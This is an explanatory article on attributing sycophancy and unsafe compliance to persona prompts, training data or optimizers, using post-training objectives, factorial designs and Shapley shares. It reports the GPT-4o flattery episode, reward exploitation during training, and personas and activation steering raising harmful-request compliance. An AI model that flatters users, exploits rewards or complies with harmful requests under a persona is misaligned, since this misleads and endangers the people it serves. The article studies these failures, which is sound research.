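# Separating the effects of persona prompts, training data and optimizer on tuned model behavior

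## What persona prompts, training data and optimizers each change

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and on the text it receives as input. That input includes the user's message and, usually, instructions that the company running the assistant places before it. Training, the company's instructions and the user's message can each cause an unwanted behavior, and the right fix depends on which one did.

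Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a café, with no line in the budget for rent, and asks for an opinion. The assistant replies: "This is a brilliant plan, and your passion shines through on every page." Researchers call this sycophancy, and they could explain it in three ways. Perhaps the company's instructions include a persona prompt, text that assigns the model a character, and the character is a warm, encouraging friend. Perhaps the training data did it: the example replies were full of praise, or the people who compared replies kept picking the flattering ones. Or perhaps the trouble lies in the optimizer, meaning the training method that turned those examples and judgments into new weights, and another method would have produced less flattery from the same data. (Programmers also use "optimizer" for the rule that computes each small weight update, such as AdamW. That is a different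 thing.)

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) pointed to training as the cause. Among several changes, the update had added a reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, since each change had looked beneficial alone. An OpenAI employee had first blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published the old wording beside the new. The old message told the model to "match the user's vibe", but OpenAI later confirmed, as Willison added to his post, that this phrase had not caused the problem.

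Yet by OpenAI's account, the new prompt relieved much of the problem before the company restored the old weights. A prompt can hide a behavior that it did not cause, so a successful prompt fix is weak evidence about where the behavior came from.

### From base model to deployed assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers train a network only to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, which does not necessarily answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and eventually about plant-breeding treaties and the Gregorian calendar.

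Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. Its classic form comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's own outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The assistant wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring replies more likely.

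Developers have since rearranged and extended these steps. Lambert describes current post-training as a many-stage process that combines three kinds of method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches format and basic instruction-following, preference optimization mostly changes style and tunes for tastes that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves performance on tasks where a program can check the answer. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most useful public example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and the saved weights (a checkpoint) for every stage. Two of its branches, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, then DPO (direct preference optimization, explained below), then reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *Where does output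 diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that Instruct's fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, so Instruct inherits whatever Think learned during fine-tuning.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning altogether. It also stresses that reinforcement learning, the last stage, can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. Later stages therefore depend on which behaviors earlier stages made likely.

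These stages all change the model's weights, whereas deployment leaves them fixed and adds text to the model's input. The developer supplies a system prompt, which contains instructions and usually the persona prompt. A chat template adds a fixed pattern of marker tokens that separates those instructions from the user's message and shows where the reply should begin. SFT teaches the model to respond to this template, but a base model has not had that training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had to append the word "Response:" to each question to get base models to answer at all. Changing the template between two models therefore changes the input, just as changing the persona does.

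Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes the division mathematically. If π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives reply y to input x, training replaces π with another function. A persona prompt s leaves π unchanged and adds tokens to the start of the input, so the reply comes from π(y | s, x). Outsiders cannot read the system prompts of most products. Willison describes Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes them for its chat products, so a user comparing two commercial assistants is usually comparing two sets of weights and two unknown prompts.

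### One preference pair, five objectives

How training changes π depends on the objective, the quantity that the method maximizes or minimizes. The café plan can illustrate every objective. Let x be the user's request, A the flattering reply, and B a candid one: "The plan leaves out rent, which will probably be your largest cost." A labeler prefers A, and the triple (x, A, B) is one item of preference data.

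SFT uses only half of it. The objective is to minimize

−log π(A | x),

which is the sum, over the tokens of A, of the negative log-probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Training makes A more likely. B plays no part, and nothing in the objective records that anyone compared A with anything.

The reward model uses both replies. It assigns any reply y to the request a number r(x, y), and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way to fit that number to human choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

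P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts that labelers pick A 73% of the time. Training minimizes −log of this probability over all the pairs, which drives the two scores apart in the direction the labelers chose. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. The assistant's own weights have not moved yet, because the reward model is a separate network, although developers often start it from a copy of the fine-tuned assistant.

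RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, then moves them. Let π₀ be the assistant after SFT, held fixed as a reference. The objective is to maximize

(average of r(x, y) over replies y sampled from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over replies has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the new model's replies. The positive number β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. At this stage, the assistant writes new replies to the café request, which need not include A or B, and the labeler's choice affects it only through the scores those replies receive.

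The best possible solution has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the scores above, with a gap of one point, and suppose that π₀ found A and B equally likely. With β = 1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The preference data are identical in all three cases. What differs is optimization strength, how far training pushes the model from its starting point toward high reward.

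Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler way to optimize for the same reward. In the version Krishnamurthy describes, the current model writes N replies to the café request, the reward model scores them, and the developer uses ordinary SFT to train the model on the best one or the best few. If the reward model has learned to score praise highly, the model is trained on the most flattering of the N replies. Like β in RLHF, N affects how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Krishnamurthy writes that the selected replies approach the RLHF optimum as N grows, but this cannot be right for a fixed β above zero, because with enough samples the top-scoring reply is always selected, whereas the RLHF optimum keeps some probability on the rest.

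DPO goes back to the original pair and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the solution for π* and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible reply. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training in place of π*, gives the quantity that DPO minimizes:

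−log σ( β · log(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − β · log(π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)) ).

At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives A an even chance of being the preferred reply. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, this chance rises only to 53% with β = 0.1, so training keeps pushing strongly in the same direction. Each update raises the likelihood of A and lowers that of B, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

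In theory, then, DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective, but they train on different text. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO trains online, on replies the current model has just written, while DPO trains offline, on replies collected beforehand. Only experiments that hold the data fixed can show how much this difference affects behavior.

### Rewards from a judge and rewards from a checker

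In RLVR, the reward comes from a program, whereas the methods described so far derive it from preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that documents one such pipeline, defines RLVR as RLHF with a deterministic, rule-based verifier in place of the learned reward model. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if not. For code, it runs the tests. The training algorithm can still be PPO, or it can be GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each reply against others sampled for the same prompt.

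RLVR cannot simply replace learning from preferences, because no program can establish that a business plan, such as the one in the café request, deserves praise. The two kinds of reward also fail in different ways. A learned reward model's scores reflect its labelers' tastes and its own errors, and a model in training can find and exploit both. A checker is much harder to exploit, but its reward does not reflect anything it does not test, so a correct solution that opens by praising the user's question gets the same reward as a curt one.

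Much recent evidence about "reinforcement learning" concerns checked rewards and should not be applied to RLHF without further argument. The labels are not fully reliable either, so anyone who attributes a behavior to a named method should first look up what the training involved. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage is called RLVR, yet Ettinger and colleagues describe prompts from both verifiable and non-verifiable domains, including general chat. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* adds that the stage uses a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, so the developers did not use the textbook objective above, which penalizes moving away from π₀. In the pipeline that OLMo-Detect documents, the 7B and 13B models (7 and 13 billion weights) did learn from a checker, but the auxiliary network that PPO uses to predict future reward was initialized from a reward model.

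### A character in the prompt and a character in the weights

The flattering café reply could come from a persona prompt or from a trained-in character, which training puts in the weights and the model shows without any persona prompt. A single reply may look the same either way. But deleting a persona prompt removes it from the next conversation without changing the weights, whereas a trained-in character stays until someone trains it away or swaps the weights.

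*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompted or trained characters persist better when a model is told to drop them. The researchers gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a sycophantic one, each once through a system prompt and once through training. They then added instructions to drop the character, for example to ignore any role-play and answer naturally, and had a separate classifier guess from the reply which character had produced it. Prompted models often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Trained characters were on average the easiest to recognize, which suggests that training had changed the models' default behavior. However, all three models have fewer than ten billion weights, and a larger model might keep a prompted character more reliably.

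Commercial assistants generally have personas shaped by both training and system prompts. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described a "default personality" that the company had designed. OpenAI promised to use training techniques and system prompts to steer it away from sycophancy.

### Why the three are hard to pull apart

A persona prompt can also become training data, as it did when Maiya and colleagues trained their characters. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character and put them in the system prompt of a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air. The teacher's replies became the chosen half of a DPO dataset. The student model answered the same requests without the statements, and its replies became the rejected half. After training, the student shows the character without a persona prompt. The prompt, the dataset and DPO each played a part in producing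 this behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar but unintended effect in the company's own models, where a reward meant for a "Nerdy" persona prompt led to more goblin metaphors in conversations without that prompt.

The training method also affects the training data. RLHF and rejection-sampling fine-tuning both train on replies that the current model writes, so changing the method, or even just β, changes the text that the model learns from next. Preference data can also depend on the method. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were between outputs of OpenAI's own fine-tuned models, with some from models already trained with PPO, and Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best model. Two teams that start with the same prompts and labelers but use different methods will soon have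 different datasets. When a study reports that PPO and DPO were given "the same data", the phrase refers to the same preference pairs, since the model also generates new text during PPO training.

The effect of a dataset depends on the training method, so a researcher cannot measure it once and subtract it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model factual questions, pushed back on its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the researchers found no overt examples of this behavior in the DPO data. When they then ran SFT on the chosen replies from the same dataset, the rate rose by less than half as much as it had with DPO. For a large part of the data, the chosen replies came from a big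 model that often gives way to users, and the rejected ones came from a small model that rarely does. DPO trains on the difference between the two, while SFT uses only the chosen replies and so loses most of what had pushed the model toward agreement.

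## Turning "what caused this?" into a comparison that can be run

Nobody can say how much flattery "the data" caused without also naming the training method, the persona prompt and the starting model. It helps to write the behavior as a rate. Let

R(p, d, o, m)

be the share of flattering replies that a developer counts after starting from model m, training it on data d with optimizer o, and deploying it with persona prompt p. The test prompts and the rule for what counts as flattery stay the same throughout. An effect is then the difference between two rates that differ in one of the four arguments. The effect of adding a persona, for instance, is R(persona, d, o, m) − R(no persona, d, o, m), and its size can change with d, o and m.

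Statisticians call the two rates potential outcomes. In medicine one of them is always missing, because a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. A developer can observe both by training two copies of the same starting model, although random choices in each run can also affect the results. Training a large model twice is expensive, so *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the missing outcome without retraining. It defines the effect of a training stage as the behavior of the finished model minus that of a model that skipped the stage's weight updates but made all the others. A stage includes both its data and its optimization settings, so the method can trace a behavior to preference optimization, for example, without showing whether the preferences or the algorithm produced it.

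### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's assistant has no persona prompt and flatters the user in 5% of its replies. In a single release, the company adds a persona, trains on new data and switches to a new optimizer, and the rate rises to 60%. To find out why, the company builds every combination of the three changes from the same starting model.

| Persona | New data | New optimizer | Flattering replies |
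|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 5% |
| yes | no | no | 10% |
| no | yes | no | 10% |
| no | no | yes | 5% |
| yes | yes | no | 30% |
| yes | no | yes | 10% |
| no | yes | yes | 20% |
| yes | yes | yes | 60% |

Only four of the eight versions need separate training, because the company can switch the persona prompt on and off without touching the weights.

Adding the persona to the old system raises the rate by 5 points, while removing it from the new system lowers the rate by 40 points. Both figures are correct measurements of "the effect of the persona".

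### Main effects, interactions and confounders

A factor's main effect is the average of its effects over all settings of the other factors. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines it this way in terms of potential outcomes. The persona adds 5 points to the old system, 20 with the new data, 5 with the new optimizer and 40 with both, so its main effect is 17.5 points. The main effect of the data is 22.5 points, and that of the optimizer is 10, the average of 0, 0, 10 and 30.

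Those four numbers for the optimizer differ because the factors interact. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) measures the interaction of two factors as the rate with both, minus the rates with each alone, plus the rate with neither. For persona and data, this is 30 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 15 points under the old optimizer and 60 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 35 points under the new one. The 20-point difference is the three-way interaction, which appears only when all three changes are present.

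Statistical software can report either kind of effect under the same label. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the medical literature, compares the two usual conventions. If an analyst codes each factor as 0 or 1 and includes every interaction, the persona's coefficient is its effect on the old system, 5 points. If the codes are −1 and +1, the coefficient is half the main effect, 8.75 points. Readers of a published coefficient need to know which coding produced it.

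Suppose the company had built only two versions, the old system and one with both the new data and the new optimizer. Flattery would have risen from 5% to 20%, and an engineer might have attributed the 15-point increase to the new optimizer, which has no effect on its own. The change of data is a confounder, a second difference between the two models that could explain the result.

Running only part of a factorial design can introduce the same problem. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five ingredients of small language models by training 16 of the 32 possible combinations, twice each. The researchers chose the 16 so that main effects and pairwise interactions could be estimated separately from each other, though not from interactions among three or more ingredients. With only three factors, halving the design is riskier. If the company built only the three single-change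 versions and the full system, it would estimate the persona's main effect as the average of 10% and 60% minus the average of 10% and 5%, or 27.5 points. The extra 10 points come from the interaction between data and optimizer, which the company could not separate from the persona's effect with these four versions.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

People who ask what caused a behavior often want to know whether it would have happened anyway. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses cholera to illustrate how epidemiologists model this question. Drinking contaminated water is not sufficient to cause the disease, since other factors must also be present. But it is necessary if every combination of factors that produces cholera includes it.

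The old assistant already flatters some users, so none of the three changes is necessary for a flattering reply. It makes more sense to ask which changes are necessary for the rate of flattery to exceed a threshold, though the answer depends on the threshold even when the measurements are the same. Suppose the company will not release an assistant that flatters in more than 15% of replies. Three versions fail: persona with data, data with optimizer, and all three together. The new data are therefore necessary for failure, but not sufficient without one of the other changes. If the limit is 25%, the persona and the data are both necessary and together sufficient, and the optimizer is neither. At 50%, all three are necessary.

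When several causes are necessary, their separate contributions overlap. Removing the persona from the full system lowers the result by 40 points, removing the new data lowers it by 50, and removing the new optimizer lowers it by 30. These drops sum to 120 points, although the total rise was only 55. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) describes the same problem in public health, where the shares of a disease attributed to each risk factor usually sum to more than 100%. A heart attack that lower blood pressure would have prevented might also have been prevented by lower cholesterol, so it is counted in full under both factors. Adding each change by itself to the old system gives a sum that is too low. The three gains total only 10 points because they leave out the effects of combining the changes.

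### When the optimizer writes its own data

In RLHF and other methods that train on the model's own replies, the optimizer changes those replies, which in turn change the outcome, so the replies are a mediator. While holding a confounder fixed removes bias from a comparison, holding the replies fixed changes what the comparison measures, because it leaves out any effect the optimizer has through them.

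*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes the aspirin's effect. A controlled direct effect compares patients with and without the drug while everyone takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. For the natural indirect effect, patients get no drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Pearl notes that ordinary trials generally cannot estimate natural effects, because that would require testing the same people twice. Repeating a test is much easier in training, because a developer can save the replies and return to the same starting weights.

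Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the natural indirect effect. They saved every reply that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They then trained the original base model on those replies with ordinary SFT, using both right and wrong replies in their original order, without the rewards. Before SFT, the base model trailed the reinforcement-learned model by 71.9 points on a set of logic puzzles. SFT reduced the gap to 0.3 points, so almost all of the optimizer's effect on accuracy passed through the text the model generated during reinforcement learning.

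However, the order of that text mattered. When Sheng and colleagues replayed it backwards, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the earliest replies. The training method also mattered, because repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved replies reduced the score almost to zero. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had found something similar in Atari games, where a learner trained only on another learner's stream of experience generally failed to match that learner's performance.

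This helps explain an apparently contrary result. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a preference optimization method with the same loss, one trained on its own fresh replies and the other on a fixed dataset. The first did better, and training the second on the first version's replies in shuffled order closed little of the gap. Tang and colleagues shuffled the data and trained on preferences, while Sheng and colleagues kept the order and trained by SFT, so the two experiments measured different effects. An engineer who reports an optimizer's effect "with the data held fixed" should therefore say which data were used and in what order.

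### Dividing the 55 points

Managers often ask for a single share per cause, with the shares adding up to the total. The best-known answer comes from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines players joining a group in random order and gives each player the average of what their arrival adds. Here the players are the three changes, which can arrive in six orders:

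| Order of arrival | Persona adds | Data add | Optimizer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| persona, data, optimizer | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| persona, optimizer, data | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| data, persona, optimizer | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| data, optimizer, persona | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| optimizer, persona, data | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| optimizer, data, persona | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| **Average** | **19.2** | **24.2** | **11.7** |

Each row adds up to 55, and so do the averages, apart from rounding. Shapley showed that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the shares sum to the total and that interchangeable players receive equal shares.

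The condition of equal treatment obscures how much of the total comes from interactions, which can be shown by giving them separate entries. *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) does this for two exposures. Extending the approach to the three changes here gives 5 points to the persona alone, 5 to the data alone and none to the optimizer alone. Another 15 belong to persona with data, 10 to data with optimizer, and 20 to all three together, so 45 of the 55 points come from combinations. The Shapley calculation splits each combination's points equally among its members, so the persona gets 5 + 15/2 + 20/3 = 19.2.

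An equal split is one convention among several. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) relaxes the equal-treatment condition so that an analyst can use knowledge of causal order. If the company counted only the orders in which the persona comes last, because deployment follows training, the shares would be 40 for the persona, 10 for the data and 5 for the optimizer.

The figure of 19.2 gives a developer a rough idea of where to look first and avoids the double counting in the three removals, but it does not predict the result of any change the company could make. Deleting the persona from the full system would leave flattery at 20%, restoring the old data would leave it at 10%, and restoring the old optimizer would leave it at 30%. To choose among these fixes, the company needs those three numbers and the cost of each fix. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi,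 2019) calls such attributions "a kind of forced linearization", and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

The shares can also change during training. In an arithmetic experiment, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) divided the training data into eight groups and trained on all 256 combinations, with three seeds each. This gave exact Shapley values at every saved checkpoint. The group that matched the test problems became dominant only later in training, and some pairs of groups switched between helping and hindering each other.

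### Percentages or log-odds

The size of an interaction, and sometimes its direction, depends on the scale. The main alternative to percentages is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. Going from 5% to 10% adds 0.75 in log-odds, while going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20. The persona adds 0.75 to the old system and 1.79 when the other two changes are present. The second effect is 2.4 times the first in log-odds but eight times the first in percentage points, so much of the apparent interaction came from starting near zero.

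With the new data, the new optimizer doubles flattery both without the persona (from 10% to 20%) and with it (from 30% to 60%). The optimizer and the persona therefore don't interact when effects are measured as ratios, but they do when effects are measured in percentage points, because the optimizer adds 10 points without the persona and 30 with it.

Even the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. With no interaction in percentage points, the persona and the new data would together produce 15% under the old optimizer. With no interaction in log-odds, they would produce 19%. If the company had measured 17% instead of 30%, the two changes would have strengthened each other in percentage points but weakened each other in log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol show the same pattern in data on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer, where the risk from both exposures is more than the sum of the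 separate effects but less than their product. They also point out that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on some scale, so reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale gives little information.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend choosing the scale by purpose. A company that wants to know how many users will encounter flattery should use percentage points. Log-odds may be better for studying how prompts work, since *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found that the effects of separate cues in a prompt are largely additive on that scale. The choice also affects the Shapley shares. The optimizer's share of the total is 21% in percentage points and 17% in log-odds. Publishing the eight raw rates lets readers calculate results on either scale.

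### Decisions to make before the first run

The first decision is which two conditions to compare. A company considering a persona for its old system needs the 5-point figure, while one considering whether to drop the persona from its new system needs the 40-point figure. The second company also has to specify what dropping the persona means, because deleting the prompt may not have the same effect as replacing it with a neutral one. Levine argues that an effect is not well defined until someone names the intervention, since reducing obesity through diet would change mortality differently from reducing it through liposuction. Training on new data always requires some method of updating the weights, so an optimizer's effect is always relative to another method.

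All versions in a comparison should start from the same checkpoint, and a general claim requires repeating the comparison from more than one checkpoint. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) put three starting models through five post-training paths. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the random seed, but whether this carried over to later GRPO training depended on the starting model.

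The prompts should resemble the use that the claim is about, since a model that flatters business plans may be blunt about history homework. There must also be enough of them; in *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a ranking that changed when he expanded the test set from 36 samples to 500. Asking each version the same questions makes comparisons fairer, but answers to the same question are related, so they are not independent evidence. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), a factorial study of manipulative prompts, accounts for this by grouping answers by question when calculating uncertainty.

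The measure needs a scale and a written rule for what counts as flattery, both set before anyone sees results. A judge that counts warmth as flattery will overstate the effect of a friendly persona. The rate at which a model gives in to users is also hard to interpret, because the model may give in out of deference or because it had low confidence in its answer.

Finally, the developer has to decide how many seeds to run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from using a limited set of test questions. Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variance between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is s points, a developer needs about 16(s/δ)² training runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level.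 With s = 5, that is 16 runs per version for a 5-point difference and about 100 for a 2-point difference. A three-way interaction combines the noise of eight versions instead of two, so detecting one of the same size takes four times as many runs per version. Testing each trained copy with the persona on and off cancels some of that noise without extra training.

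## Testing a persona prompt with the weights held fixed

A persona prompt is the only one of the three possible causes that a developer can test without training anything. The developer keeps the weights and questions the same, changes only the system prompt, and compares how often the behavior appears. Both rates come from one finished model, so they avoid the noise between training runs that makes the other comparisons take so much compute. The choice of questions and the random sampling of replies still add some noise, but asking more questions and sampling more replies reduces it with little compute.

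The hard part of this test is choosing a prompt to compare with the persona prompt. In the invented example, the fully updated assistant flattered users in 60% of its replies with the persona prompt and in 20% without it. The character described in the prompt may not account for all of that 40-point difference. Part of it could come from the prompt's length (perhaps fifty words), its particular wording, or its use of space where other instructions might have been.

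### Choosing what to compare the persona with

The natural first run uses no system prompt. It measures how much flattery the weights produce alone, which keeps the developer from attributing the first 20% to the persona. Simply leaving the system prompt out may not be enough. When it is missing, the chat template of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, inserts a default sentence that tells the model it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. Printing the exact text that reaches the model is a useful check for such insertions.

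The developer next tests a neutral prompt of the same length as the persona, such as fifty words about date formats and units. If this prompt raised flattery from 20% to 26%, then 6 of the 40 points would come from having a system prompt and not from the character in it. To avoid crediting the character with the effect of one adjective, the developer also writes several paraphrases of the persona before seeing any results, then reports the average effect and the spread.

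Testers need to compare the persona with the vendor's default prompt because a persona often replaces it. If the default included an instruction to be candid, installing the persona also removes that instruction, and a comparison with a blank prompt would miss the effect of removing it. Customers also need the comparison with the default, since they would otherwise get that prompt.

Finally, the chat template has to stay the same, because it is part of the input. A test script may use another model's markers by mistake, and even official templates differ. Google's template for Gemma 3 has no separate place for system instructions and puts them at the start of the user's first message, so the same system prompt produces a slightly different input on Gemma than on Llama. Placement may matter little for some tasks. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) moved the constraints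 in an instruction-following test from the user's message to the system prompt, and the strict scores of five models changed by at most 0.3 points, though this result may not hold for flattery.

The same procedure works for other text in the input, such as a user profile that makes a model more agreeable.

### The same personality by prompt and by steering

The largest recent test of this kind, *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measures safety. It tests models with 25 personas, including a neutral one, written from the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models received about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, such as medicine, fraud and privacy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage of unsafe replies.

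They also gave models the same personalities without describing them in words, through activation steering. As a network processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a direction for conscientiousness, the researchers ran 200 pairs of sentences through the model, one sentence in each pair showing high conscientiousness and the other low, and averaged the difference in activations. At test time they added a multiple of this vector v to the model's activations h:

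h′ = h + α · v.

Steering, like prompting, does not change the weights. The number α sets the strength of the steering. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe replies for the neutral prompt and for the 24 other personas.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt and example dialogues | Persona by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
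| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

Llama looked like the safest of the four models under persona prompts but by far the most dangerous under steering. The ranking of personas by danger under prompting was similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, but it did not predict which personas were dangerous under steering. On Llama, a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness gave 3.8% unsafe replies when prompted and 81.8% when steered, the highest rate of any steered persona. The careless persona's rate was lower under steering, at 29.5% compared with 41.4% under prompting.

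Steering may have produced different results because it applied more personality than prompting did. Li and colleagues had a judge model rate how strongly answers to everyday questions showed each trait, and chose the α that best matched steering to prompting on average, but the match was loosest for the conscientious, agreeable persona, which matters most here. The result at the weakest steering is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the overall unsafe rate was only 11.3%, yet the five personas tested still came out in nearly the reverse of their order under prompting. Across all 24 personas on Llama, the reversal is only a tendency (a rank correlation of −0.37, p = 0.07), and Gemma does not show it. So a good score under prompting doesn't predict a good score under steering, or reliably predict a bad one.

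Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Earlier work had found a direction in activations associated with refusing requests, and on Llama the conscientiousness vector points partly away from it. This doesn't explain all the unsafe behavior, because steering toward *either* end of openness, extraversion or agreeableness pushed Llama's unsafe rate to 40% or more, and two opposite vectors cannot both point away from refusal. Disturbing the activations in any direction probably causes some of the increase. Steering with a random vector of the same size would test this, much as a neutral prompt serves as a control for a persona prompt.

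The prompt comparison is also imperfect because the neutral prompt and the personas differ in format. The neutral prompt has 23 words and describes a helpful AI assistant, while the personas have about 50 words and begin "You are a person who". This difference seems harmless on Llama, where the kind, cooperative persona scored 2.7%, below the neutral prompt, despite its longer format. On both Qwen models, however, every persona scored above the neutral prompt, including the kind ones, so part of the rise there could come from the format.

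The wording of a persona prompt also affects scores. The "Machiavellianism" and "Narcissism" personas have the same trait profile under different labels. On Llama they scored 23.5% and 35.0%, and on Gemma 51.3% and 39.9%. Repeat runs of the same prompt varied by only one or two points, so noise between runs does not explain these gaps.

### When the control itself needs checking

The example dialogues in the table are five harmless exchanges that show the persona in use. Adding them on Llama cut the unsafe rate from 17.3% to 5.9%. Li and colleagues also ran neutral dialogues with no persona, and the rate was 2.8%, against 3.3% for the baseline. Harmless examples thus lower harmful compliance by themselves, so the earlier drop includes that effect as well as any softening of the persona.

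The control may be flawed, though. The researchers filled all 25 persona slots with neutral dialogues, which should produce nearly equal scores. Instead, the slot for the careless persona scored 9.1% and the slot for the conscientious, agreeable persona scored 0.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that neutral examples carry hints of personality, but it seems more likely that some persona text stayed in the input. If so, the fairest comparison is within the neutral slot, where the rate fell from 3.3% to 0.5%, and the examples protect more than the headline figures show.

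### What steering can and cannot imitate

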